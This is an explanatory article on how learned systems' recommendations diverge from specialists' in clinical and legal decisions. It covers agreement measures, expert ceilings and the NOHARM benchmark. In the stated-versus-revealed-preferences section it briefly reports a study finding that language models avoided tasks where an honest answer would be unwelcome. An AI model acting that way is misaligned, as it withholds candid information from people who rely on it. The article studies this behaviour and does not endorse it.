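# Gaps between a learned system's preferences and expert recommendations in specialised domains

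## What does it mean for a learned system to disagree with an expert?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. Training leads the program to rank some options above others. This ranking, as shown by its choices or scores, is the system's preference, though the term does not imply feelings. Specialists in medicine, chip design, software, law and finance rank the same options, sometimes differently. The gap is the measured difference between the two rankings on the same cases.

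*Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (Sumner, Motani and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a test of the dosing program CURATE.AI at a hospital in Singapore. The program fits a curve to a patient's own history of doses and responses, then recommends the dose at the curve's lowest point if that point meets the clinical target. For one patient, a 62-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who took premixed insulin, the program recommended 36 to 38 units at each of four follow-up visits. Her doctor, who received the recommendation and made the final decision, prescribed 34 units at the first three visits and 38 at the fourth.

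This case doesn't show which dose was better for the woman. Sumner and colleagues tested whether the program was workable in a clinic, not whether it improved health, and only three of their eighteen recruits reached the stage where the program could give advice. The woman could also take only one dose at a time, so no one saw how she would have done on the other.

The program's advice depended on which measure of her glucose it used. It recommended 36 units based on the share of time her glucose sensor read within a target range, and 38 based on how much her glucose swung. A third measure, a blood test that reflects average glucose over months, produced no recommendation because the curve never dipped below the target. The two recommendations were as far apart as the lower one was from the doctor's 34. Agreement with a doctor could also depend on the input. For a 30-year-old man with high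 blood pressure, the program and his doctor agreed on 7.5 milligrams of his drug at all four visits, but one way of reading his clinic measurements would have given 10 milligrams at three of them.

### Forms of a learned preference

CURATE.AI's preference was a dose. Many other treatment systems come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions lead to good results. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It often also produces an estimate of each action's value, which is the total future reward expected after taking that action now. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy usually chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

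How large a disagreement looks can depend on whether it is measured against the system's policy or its value estimates. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts patients into 750 states and compares 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system often gave several combinations similar values. A doctor who then picked the second-highest-valued combination would count as disagreeing with the policy while hardly disagreeing with the value estimates.

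A reward model scores a finished output, such as a paragraph or a piece of code, and developers use the scores to train another model. They train the reward model itself on pairs of outputs in which someone has marked the better one. They commonly fit the scores so that the predicted probability of someone choosing output A over output B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). This formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so the predicted probability of someone choosing the first output is about 88% whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 12 and 10.

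Language models usually recommend in prose, and the recommendation can change with the wording of a question or from one run to the next. To find out what such a model prefers, a researcher may have to ask repeatedly or make it choose from a fixed list. In chip design, an optimiser is a program that tries many placements of a chip's components and settles on the layout with the best score it can find. The optimiser prefers that layout to an engineer's only in the sense that its scoring formula, which may reward short wiring, rates the layout higher.

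All of these preferences depend on what the builders chose to measure. The outcome people want, such as health, a working chip or maintainable code, is often slow or awkward to observe, so builders train the system on a measurable proxy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built an insulin-dosing system around keeping blood glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 millimoles per litre. Doctors care about that range because good control reduces complications and deaths, but those take years to appear, while glucose can be measured within minutes. Even a sensible proxy can leave a lot out, and a system that trains hard on it can drift from the outcome people want.

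### Forms of expert advice

The doctor in Singapore supplied one specialist's judgement. This is the easiest kind of expert recommendation to collect, but also the most affected by one person's habits, so researchers often convene a panel instead. Wang and colleagues had a panel of experts agree on insulin doses and used the consensus as the reference for everyone else, both people and machines.

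Specialists write professional guidelines in advance for a whole class of patients. The guidelines often leave several options open, which makes it hard to measure how far a system departs from them. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026), Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues at the company Metadvice and the University of Bern turned diabetes guidelines into a decision tree, with some added expert knowledge. The tree takes 61 facts about a patient and returns one of 38 drug combinations. The team could then count departures from "the guideline", though the count depends partly on how they built the tree.

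A learned system can also be compared with past practice, the record of what clinicians actually did. Researchers often use this record because hospitals already have it, but it is easy to mistake for a recommendation. In the 256 treatment episodes that Lozhkina and colleagues set aside for testing, clinicians had strictly followed the guideline in 37, while the learned system matched it in 144. The system's result is less impressive given that the team had first trained it to copy the guideline. Still, how far the system is from the experts differs considerably here depending on whether the experts are the people who wrote the guideline or the people who treated the patients.

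Clinicians have many reasons to depart from what they would advise on paper. A drug may cost too much, or a patient may refuse it. Habit also matters. Sumner and colleagues found that doctors were hesitant to adjust established doses more often than usual, even in a study that required it. An unchanged dose in the records may reflect such caution rather than a considered view that the dose was right.

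Whether a system appears to be wrong can depend on which experts it is compared with, as one sepsis case in Sivaraman and colleagues' study shows. The patient was 63 and had low blood pressure. Her treating clinician increased the vasopressor and left her fluids unchanged. When senior physicians later reviewed the case without seeing the system's advice, most chose the reverse, more fluid and no change in the vasopressor, which was also what the AI Clinician recommended. The system's advice would therefore count as wrong on both treatments if judged by the patient's record, but right if judged by the panel majority. That majority consists of only a handful of doctors, so it shouldn't be treated as the truth either.

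A system can also be trained to predict past practice. *ClinicNet* describes a system that learned to predict which tests, drugs and procedures a hospital clinician would order next, and did so more accurately than checklists written by committees of clinicians. But accuracy here means matching clinicians' actual orders, so a checklist scores lower when it includes a worthwhile test that busy clinicians skip.

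### Three comparisons

The most obvious comparison is between the system and an expert. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for 40 patients and found that their system's insulin doses differed from the expert panel's by 1.18 units on average. This number is hard to interpret on its own, because a difference of that size could be negligible or alarming.

A system's disagreement with experts is easier to interpret when compared with how much experts disagree with one another. Fifteen doctors dosed the same patients, and their average distance from the panel was 1.46 units for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. The system's distance fell between those of the intermediate and senior groups. The level of agreement among experts is the expert ceiling, and it can be low. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites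 an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist judged it. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports similar disagreement in law, where the most lenient fifth of New York City judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

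Some disagreements between a learned system and an expert arise because one of them is wrong. A doctor's note either contains an emergency instruction or does not, so two reviewers who disagree about that cannot both be right. But competent reviewers can differ on whether the note is complete enough. Many decisions in intensive care also allow for reasonable disagreement. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) often faced several plausible plans with no clear right answer, and a system that picks one of those plans has not obviously made a mistake when a doctor picks another.

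Comparing the outcomes of each party's recommendations is a more direct way to judge which are better, and the cleanest way to do this is a randomised trial. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to insulin doses from the Shanghai group's system or from senior specialists. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The results were compatible with a difference anywhere from 2.7 points in the specialists' favour to 8.0 in the system's, so the system met the researchers' criterion of being no more than 6 points worse. Doctors reviewed the system's recommendations but adopted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the system's own preferences. The outcome was still a proxy, because five days of glucose readings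 cannot show which patients will avoid kidney disease.

Without a trial, researchers often check old records to see whether patients did better when their treatment happened to match the system's advice. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, clinicians had given exactly the recommended insulin dose 27.3% of the time in one set of hospital records and 20.3% in another, and glucose control was best where the given and recommended doses were close. At most, this suggests that following the advice helps, because a patient with steady glucose is easy to dose. The clinician and the system will tend to agree on the dose, and the patient will tend to do well whoever chooses it.

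### Four sources of a gap

When a system and an expert disagree, the explanation is usually one or more of the following.

- Different goals: general practitioners in Lozhkina and colleagues' study resisted one of the system's drug swaps because of cost and possible side effects, while the system's target covered only blood sugar and weight.
- Different information: an intensive-care doctor can raise a patient's legs or use ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help, and the AI Clinician has neither result.
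- An error by the system: the third of the AI Clinician's five fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, an amount that one clinician likened to "sprinkling water on her".
- An error by the expert: Louisiana judges handed out sentences about 6% longer after upset losses by a state university's football team, according to research that Ludwig and Mullainathan review.

The size of a gap between a system's recommendations and an expert's decisions does not show what caused it. Suppose a judge is deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, and for simplicity the only worry is a missed court date. A consistent judge would jail the defendant when the probability of a missed date exceeds some threshold, which depends on how bad the judge thinks a missed date is compared with jailing someone unnecessarily. Now suppose a system estimates the probability at 20%, applies a threshold of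 30% and recommends release, but the judge orders detention. The judge may have a threshold of 15%, or may have heard something in court that justifies raising the probability to 40%. Perhaps the system misjudged the file, and an accurate reading gives 40%. Or perhaps the judge misread the file, and 20% was right. The records would look identical in all four cases. Collecting ten thousand such disagreements would give a precise estimate of the gap's size but would still not distinguish between these explanations.

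A change in the gap is also hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who worked with a system that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they disagreed with the system on nearly 30% of the scans it marked as positive, but by the second year they disagreed on only about 13%. They may have learned to see clots they used to miss. They may also have started to defer to the system, in which case the gap shrank without anyone getting better at diagnosis.

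Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proved that under either of two conditions, some combination of goals and private information can explain any pattern of decisions without systematic prediction mistakes by the judge. The first is that every recorded fact about a defendant might affect what the judge values. The second is that nothing limits how the jailed defendants might have behaved had they gone free. The second condition matters because courts only learn whether a defendant turns up if a judge releases that defendant.

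Further assumptions can help distinguish mistakes from unusual goals or private information. Rambachan assumed that certain facts, such as a history of missed court dates, affect a judge's predictions but not the judge's values. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges gives some indication of how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. This puts an upper limit on how often the jailed defendants would have missed court. A judge might release one group and jail another that is alike in every respect that might affect the judge's values. If the released group misses court more often than the upper limit for the jailed group, neither unusual goals nor private information can explain the choice. By this test, at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013.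 The estimate depends on the assumption about values, which would be false for a judge who jails people with a history of missed court dates because they seem to deserve it, whatever they are likely to do next.

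## How is the gap measured?

Every measure of the gap starts with a system's and an expert's recommendations on the same cases. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient, the results fit in a four-cell table. Suppose a system and an expert have reviewed the same 100 patients.

| | Expert: treat | Expert: don't treat |
|---|---|---|
| **System: treat** | 10 | 10 |
| **System: don't treat** | 10 | 70 |

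Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the two recommendations match. Here it is (10 + 70)/100, or 80%.

Much of this agreement could be luck. The system and the expert each recommended treatment for 20 of the 100 patients. If each had picked 20 patients at random, both would have recommended treatment in about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and no treatment in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would have agreed about 68% of the time.

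Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ). The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

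Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed, which put chance agreement at 86%. When the researchers altered the data so that the specialists still agreed on 53 dogs but passed only about half the dogs, kappa rose to 0.77.

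Some statisticians think this correction goes too far. Two cardiologists may both prescribe a drug to nearly everyone because nearly everyone needs it, yet kappa counts most of their agreement as chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* attributes the problem to how the formula estimates chance agreement, which assumes that experts always guess.

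Reporting agreement on each answer separately therefore helps. The F1 score for an answer is twice the number of cases in which both parties chose it, divided by the number of times the system chose it plus the number of times the expert did. In the example, F1 is 2 × 10/(20 + 20) = 0.50 for "treat" and 2 × 70/(80 + 80) = 0.875 for "don't treat". Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, about 0.69, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. For the dogs, F1 was 0.94 for "fit to breed" and 0.22 for "unfit", which shows that the specialists had trouble with "unfit".

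### Scales and rankings

Many recommendations are not yes-or-no. A nurse or a chatbot may have to choose among five levels of urgency, and a near miss is better than a wild one. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases in which the system chose level i and the expert chose level j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that combination. Matches have no penalty. If every mismatch has a penalty of 1, the result is ordinary kappa. A common alternative is a penalty of (i − j)², which penalises an error of four levels 16 times as heavily as an error of one.

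Reward models score each output separately but learn from pairs, so researchers often test them on pairs too. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the output the expert prefers. Random guessing gives 50%. Every pair counts equally, whether one answer is dangerous or the two are almost equally good.

For a longer list of options, researchers use rank correlation. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that the two parties put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, this equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports an average tau of −0.2 between one model's rankings and those of specialists, which corresponds to ordering about 40% of pairs as the specialists did.

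Spearman's rho uses the distance between ranks instead. If d is the difference between an option's two ranks and n is the number of options, then ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). If a system and a doctor rank five treatments identically except that they swap the top two, tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9. Swapping the bottom two instead would give the same values, although only a swap at the top would change which treatment the patient receives.

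### Disagreement weighted by harm

Among the 100 patients, the 10 whom only the expert would treat might be emergencies, while the 10 whom both would treat are routine. The system would then have missed every emergency, but raw agreement would still be 80% and kappa would still be 0.375, because the four counts in the table would not change. Both figures would also be the same if the 10 missed patients had minor complaints that would clear up without treatment.

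A researcher can distinguish these situations by assigning each disagreement a penalty and averaging the penalties over all cases. Suppose a missed emergency carries a penalty of 50 points, and a missed minor complaint or an unnecessary treatment carries a penalty of 1. The average is (10 × 50 + 10 × 1)/100 = 5.1 points per patient if the system missed emergencies, and 0.2 if it missed minor complaints. One weakness is that someone has to choose the penalties, though NOHARM, a benchmark for medical advice, uses specialists' ratings of harm rather than invented numbers. The calculation also assumes that the expert was right.

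A simpler approach is to report errors in each direction separately. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases that physicians had sorted into four levels of urgency. When a case had a single correct level, the tool chose it about 66% of the time. But in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also erred on 65% of the mildest cases, mostly by suggesting an unnecessary appointment, which is much less likely to cause harm. The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses.

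Weighted kappa can be high even when a system makes dangerous errors, because its usual penalties depend on the size of an error and not on its direction or on how sick the patient is. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots and compared the urgency of their advice with levels set by a panel of clinicians. Weighted kappa was between 0.84 and 0.92, which looks excellent, but the chatbots advised too little urgency on 8%, 16% and 22% of the 50 high-risk questions.

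### Four AI systems and acute heart failure

In *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) compared four AI systems with the physicians who had treated 100 consecutive patients for acute heart failure at a hospital in Athens in the second half of 2025. All these patients had weakly pumping hearts. Another 100 patients, who were short of breath for other reasons, served only to test diagnosis.

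In May 2026 the researchers gave each system a standardised written description of every case. The systems were the standard and subscription versions of ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek, and a program that looked up European cardiology guidelines before answering. Their agreement with the physicians, measured by kappa, varied widely between treatments.

| Treatment | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Plus | DeepSeek | Guideline program |
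|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inotropes (strengthen the heartbeat) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Intravenous diuretics (remove excess fluid) | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Breathing support by mask | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Intubation | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Beta-blockers (slow the heart) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

No system was closest to the physicians throughout. The guideline program agreed with them most on intubation and least on inotropes.

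The kappa for beta-blockers is negative even though ChatGPT and the physicians agreed on 90 of the 100 patients. The published figures imply that ChatGPT recommended the drug for 99 patients and the physicians for 91, and that they never agreed on withholding it. The agreement expected by chance was therefore 0.91 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.01, or 90.2%, slightly more than the 90% observed. The negative kappa reflects ChatGPT's failure to identify any of the nine patients from whom the physicians withheld the drug, rather than generally bad advice on beta-blockers. The low kappas for diuretics, also a standard treatment for acute heart failure, may have a similar cause.

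The choice of measure can change which system appears to agree more closely with the physicians. For SGLT2 inhibitors, another class of heart failure drug, the guideline program had higher raw agreement with the physicians than ChatGPT did (87% against 81%) but a lower kappa (0.25 against 0.32). A system and the physicians can also agree on a drug but disagree about when to start it. The median start for SGLT2 inhibitors was day 2 for the physicians and day 4 for ChatGPT Plus.

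These results come from one hospital and a fairly small number of patients. The systems read a summary that someone else had prepared, while the physicians could examine the patient and look at the scans. For intubation, the systems could answer "possible", which the researchers counted as yes, but the physicians could answer only yes or no. The physicians made their decisions during routine care, and no independent panel reviewed them, so a higher kappa means a system was closer to what this hospital did, not necessarily that its advice was better.

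Both versions of ChatGPT ran the same model, GPT-5.5 Instant, but had kappas of 0.25 and 0.05 on intubation. Some of this difference may be random variation between runs. Xiao and colleagues asked their chatbots every question twice, and the weighted kappa between the urgency of a chatbot's first and second advice ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across chatbots. Such inconsistency makes it harder for a system to agree closely with experts.

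### The expert ceiling

Zakynthinos and colleagues did not measure how often a second group of physicians would have made the same decisions. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether a kappa of 0.45 on inotropes is disappointing or about as good as anyone could expect.

In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two human experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of practice, their kappas with each other were only 0.45 to 0.64. A system that reached a kappa of 0.55 with one of these experts would agree with that expert about as well as the other expert did. But Xiao and colleagues' two physicians had a kappa of 0.86 when they judged whether the chatbots' answers were clinically acceptable, so a system that reached 0.55 on that task would agree with a physician much less than the physicians agreed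 with each other.

The ceiling is only useful if the experts and the system get the same cases and information, and researchers use the same measure for both. In software, researchers can set a similar baseline by asking maintainers to review both human-written and model-written patches.

A system's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another need to be measured against the same reference. Studies often compare a system with the average of several experts, then compare the result with how well individual experts agree with one another. This favours the system, because averaging cancels out much of the experts' individual variation. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of 16 experts was 0.158, and a language model's correlation with the experts' average was substantially higher.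 The paper presents this as evidence that the model tracked expert opinion more consistently than the experts tracked each other.

A human expert would get a similar boost from being compared with an average of other experts. If each expert's score is a shared judgement plus independent noise, and any two experts correlate at r, then one expert's correlation with the average of k others is r√k/√(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this is about 0.34, more than twice the correlation between two individuals, even though the experts are no more skilled. The fair comparison for a system's correlation with the expert average is therefore each expert's correlation with the average of the others. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results.

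A system that reaches the expert ceiling can still be wrong, since experts can share a mistake, and a system better than the experts would disagree with them whenever they were wrong. A high ceiling may also partly reflect how the researchers set up the task. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians agreed at 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, but all three co-wrote the study and worked from the same collection of guidelines. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, later ran the cases on other models and had a physician on their own team review some of the answers. On 15 disputed answers, the level of urgency this physician thought was right fell within the original panel's accepted range only six times. These answers were unusually contentious, so the result doesn't overturn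 the panel's labels in general, but it suggests that another panel would have labelled some cases differently.

### When experts split

When experts disagree about a case, researchers have to decide what to compare the system with. Counting a match with any expert is a generous standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites an automated grader whose agreement was 0.83 with at least one expert but only 0.51 with the majority.

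Many studies settle disagreements between experts by taking a panel's majority view or asking another expert to adjudicate. Xiao and colleagues had two physicians score each answer separately, and a third, more senior physician settled the important disagreements without knowing which chatbot had written the answer. The researchers calculated agreement between the first two physicians from their original scores, because adjudication would have removed those disagreements. Adjudication makes scoring easier by producing one answer per case, but the final data then don't distinguish easy cases from those that needed a casting vote.

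Researchers sometimes exclude hard cases. Xiao and colleagues dropped 10 candidate questions because their panel could not settle on a stable answer. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch clear errors, but it leaves out the cases in which a gap between a system and an expert is hardest to interpret.

Researchers can instead keep the spread of opinion. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency for half of their 60 cases. About 96% of the tool's answers to these cases were acceptable. However, when both the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable, the tool chose the later visit 73% of the time. Counting only acceptable answers would not have revealed this tendency towards less urgent care.

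With a larger panel, researchers can record how many experts chose each option. Suppose six of ten doctors would give a patient more fluid and four would not. A system that recommends fluid agrees with 60% of the doctors, the highest agreement possible on this case. Two doctors picked at random would agree with each other only 47% of the time. If the researchers kept only the majority view, the same system would score 100% and one that advised against fluid would score zero, even though four of the ten doctors agreed with it.

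### Stated and revealed preferences

A language model's recommendation depends on how a researcher obtains it. The researcher can ask the model what it prefers, or present a decision and record what it chooses. Economists call the results stated and revealed preferences, and for people the two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in reply to general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios.

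Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) used both methods in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* to study how language models weigh human experts against algorithms. They first asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their trust in each, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. On average, every model rated the human experts higher, by 5 to 31 points.

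The researchers then turned six of the tasks into bets. A model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm to make the next prediction. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better predictor would have chosen each equally often. The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks. They chose it 70% of the time when predicting students' performance and 53% of the time when predicting heart disease, where they chose the human 35% of the time and otherwise expressed no preference. When the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models did not consistently favour either, which suggests that the word "algorithm" caused the preference.

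The ratings and the bets are not perfectly comparable. The models had no track record to consider when they gave their ratings, and it isn't contradictory to trust doctors in general but bet on an algorithm that has done well. It is harder to defend betting on an algorithm that was right half the time over a human who was right nine times in ten.

Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets, reversing the earlier pattern. The average difference in trust ratings was close to zero, but the models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. They were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and there was only borderline evidence that their bets were still biased towards algorithms. Measurements of such preferences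 may therefore be out of date within two years.

The bets may also not have revealed a preference at all, since no model stood to win or lose money. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that hypothetical choices are not enough. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the chosen one. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which could matter in medicine or law, where specialists often have to give bad news. This design is closer to a real choice than an imaginary bet is, though it isn't clear that a model gives anything up by doing a task, as a person does by losing money.

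Forcing a model to choose can also create the appearance of a preference where there is little or none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, when asked directly and when choosing between actions in moral dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it always had to pick a side, and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions. The correlation rose because the researchers excluded those answers, leaving only the firmer preferences. But when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time. This left too few choices for a reliable ranking, and the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

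The format of an answer can also greatly affect the gap with experts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models, not including ChatGPT Health, on Ramaswamy and colleagues' four emergency cases. With the original exam-style instructions, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the figure was 21% if the models had to answer with a single letter and 50% if they could answer freely. All the free answers that counted as errors told the patient to get care the same day, which the four-level scale rated as less urgent than going to the emergency department now.

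## How far do language models' medical recommendations depart from specialists'?

In triage studies, chatbots judge only how urgently each patient needs care. A doctor who consults a specialist usually wants a whole plan, which may include tests, a drug, a referral and advice on what to watch for. A language model's plan can leave out the most important item even when everything it includes is sensible.

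*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that counts missing recommendations as well as bad ones. The first version was published in December 2025. The mid-2026 version uses the same cases but tests newer models, scores them differently and includes a randomised study of physicians.

### From a consultation to a score

The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where a primary-care doctor can send a written question to a specialist, who reads the patient's records and replies without seeing the patient. Three physicians sampled a database of 4,356 such consultations and picked 149 candidates. They altered details such as ages and laboratory values so that no one could identify the patients. Specialists from several institutions then checked the cases and the original advice and made small corrections or additions to 61% of them. The final set has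 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology.

To list what a doctor might plausibly do in each case, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions. They received 17,278, which came to 4,249 actions after they merged duplicates. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. In all, 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings.

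They used a version of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which the research organisation RAND developed with clinicians at the University of California at Los Angeles to combine scientific evidence with expert opinion. Panels have traditionally used it to judge procedures for whole classes of patients. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, includes a sample form for severe chest pain, on which experts rate bypass surgery and a less invasive way of opening the arteries for each combination of diseased arteries and heart strength. The method defines care as appropriate when, leaving out cost, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing" (quoted in Penn Medicine, 2018).

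Ratings run from 1 to 9. Wu and colleagues combined them with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm, so a rating also reflects how harmful a mistake could be. Leaving out an appropriate action is an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one is an error of commission.

| Rating | Experts' judgement | Error | Potential harm | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Omission | Severe | 24 |
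| 8 | Appropriate | Omission | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate | Omission | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None | None assigned | One-third |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Commission | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Commission | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Commission | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Otherwise the researchers moved it down one level.

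In one case, a 68-year-old woman with melanoma that had spread had a serious reaction five days after a dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, with a rash, shaking, bluish skin and unstable blood pressure. She recovered and wanted to continue treatment, with her next dose due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, involving her oncologist and urgently referring her to an allergist, who might reintroduce the drug gradually where intensive care was available. The grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and advised a slower infusion after drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer. Going ahead with an infusion that should have been cancelled is an error of commission. At least in the paper's abridged version, the plan also lacks a referral to an allergist, which would be an error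 of omission.

To illustrate the 2026 scoring with invented ratings for this case, suppose the specialists gave 9 to cancelling the dose, 8 to the referral, 7 to explaining the warning signs and 1 to repeating the infusion. The three appropriate actions have weights of 24, 8 and 1, which total 33. A plan that cancels the dose and explains the warning signs but omits the referral has a recall of 25/33, or 76%. Its precision, the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, is 100%. A plan that repeats the infusion but includes the referral and the warning signs has a recall of 9/33, or 27%. Repeating the infusion also has a weight of 24, so this plan's precision is 9/(9 + 24), also 27%. Each plan omits one of the three appropriate actions, but their F1 scores, calculated as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), are 0.86 and 0.27.

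Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 by searching a grid for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. The weights are not based on an estimate of how much worse a severe harm is than a mild one, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

A language model grades each plan by matching it to the list of rated actions. It agreed with physicians on this matching about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

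### Omissions and unnecessary care

The 2026 version covers 45 language models and four clinical tools that search medical articles or guidelines before answering, though its main results concern 20 of the models and the four tools. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. AMBOSS, which sells a medical reference service, says its own AI tool had the 2.9% rate. The clinical tools did better as a group than the four best general models, and the differences among the tools were not statistically significant.

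Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and nearly every system had lower recall than precision. The models were therefore more likely to leave out something the specialists wanted than to recommend something they opposed.

The models may still have understood the case. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and the grader was strict about actions that a plan implied without stating. A doctor who reads "refer urgently to an allergist" will probably also tell the patient why. Wu and colleagues accept that it may be unfair to call such gaps errors, and that a doctor would make a greater mistake by following the plan as if it were complete. But the problem isn't confined to counselling, since excluding any one category of action had little effect on the ranking of models.

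For comparison, the researchers scored a plan that recommends nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Such a plan can only make errors of omission, so 37% is roughly the share of cases in which all three physicians gave some action a 9. Wu and colleagues use the figure to argue that refusing to use AI has risks of its own when specialists are hard to reach. This is fair for patients who would otherwise get no advice, but a primary-care doctor without a specialist or a chatbot would still do something.

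The models did worse in the December 2025 version. The best made about 12 to 15 severe errors over the 100 cases and the worst made about 40, while the plan that recommends nothing had 29. By that count, using the worst models was riskier than doing nothing. Newer models may account for some of the improvement since then. The researchers must also have changed how they count errors, because a do-nothing plan with severe errors in 37 of the 100 cases would have at least 37 errors, not 29.

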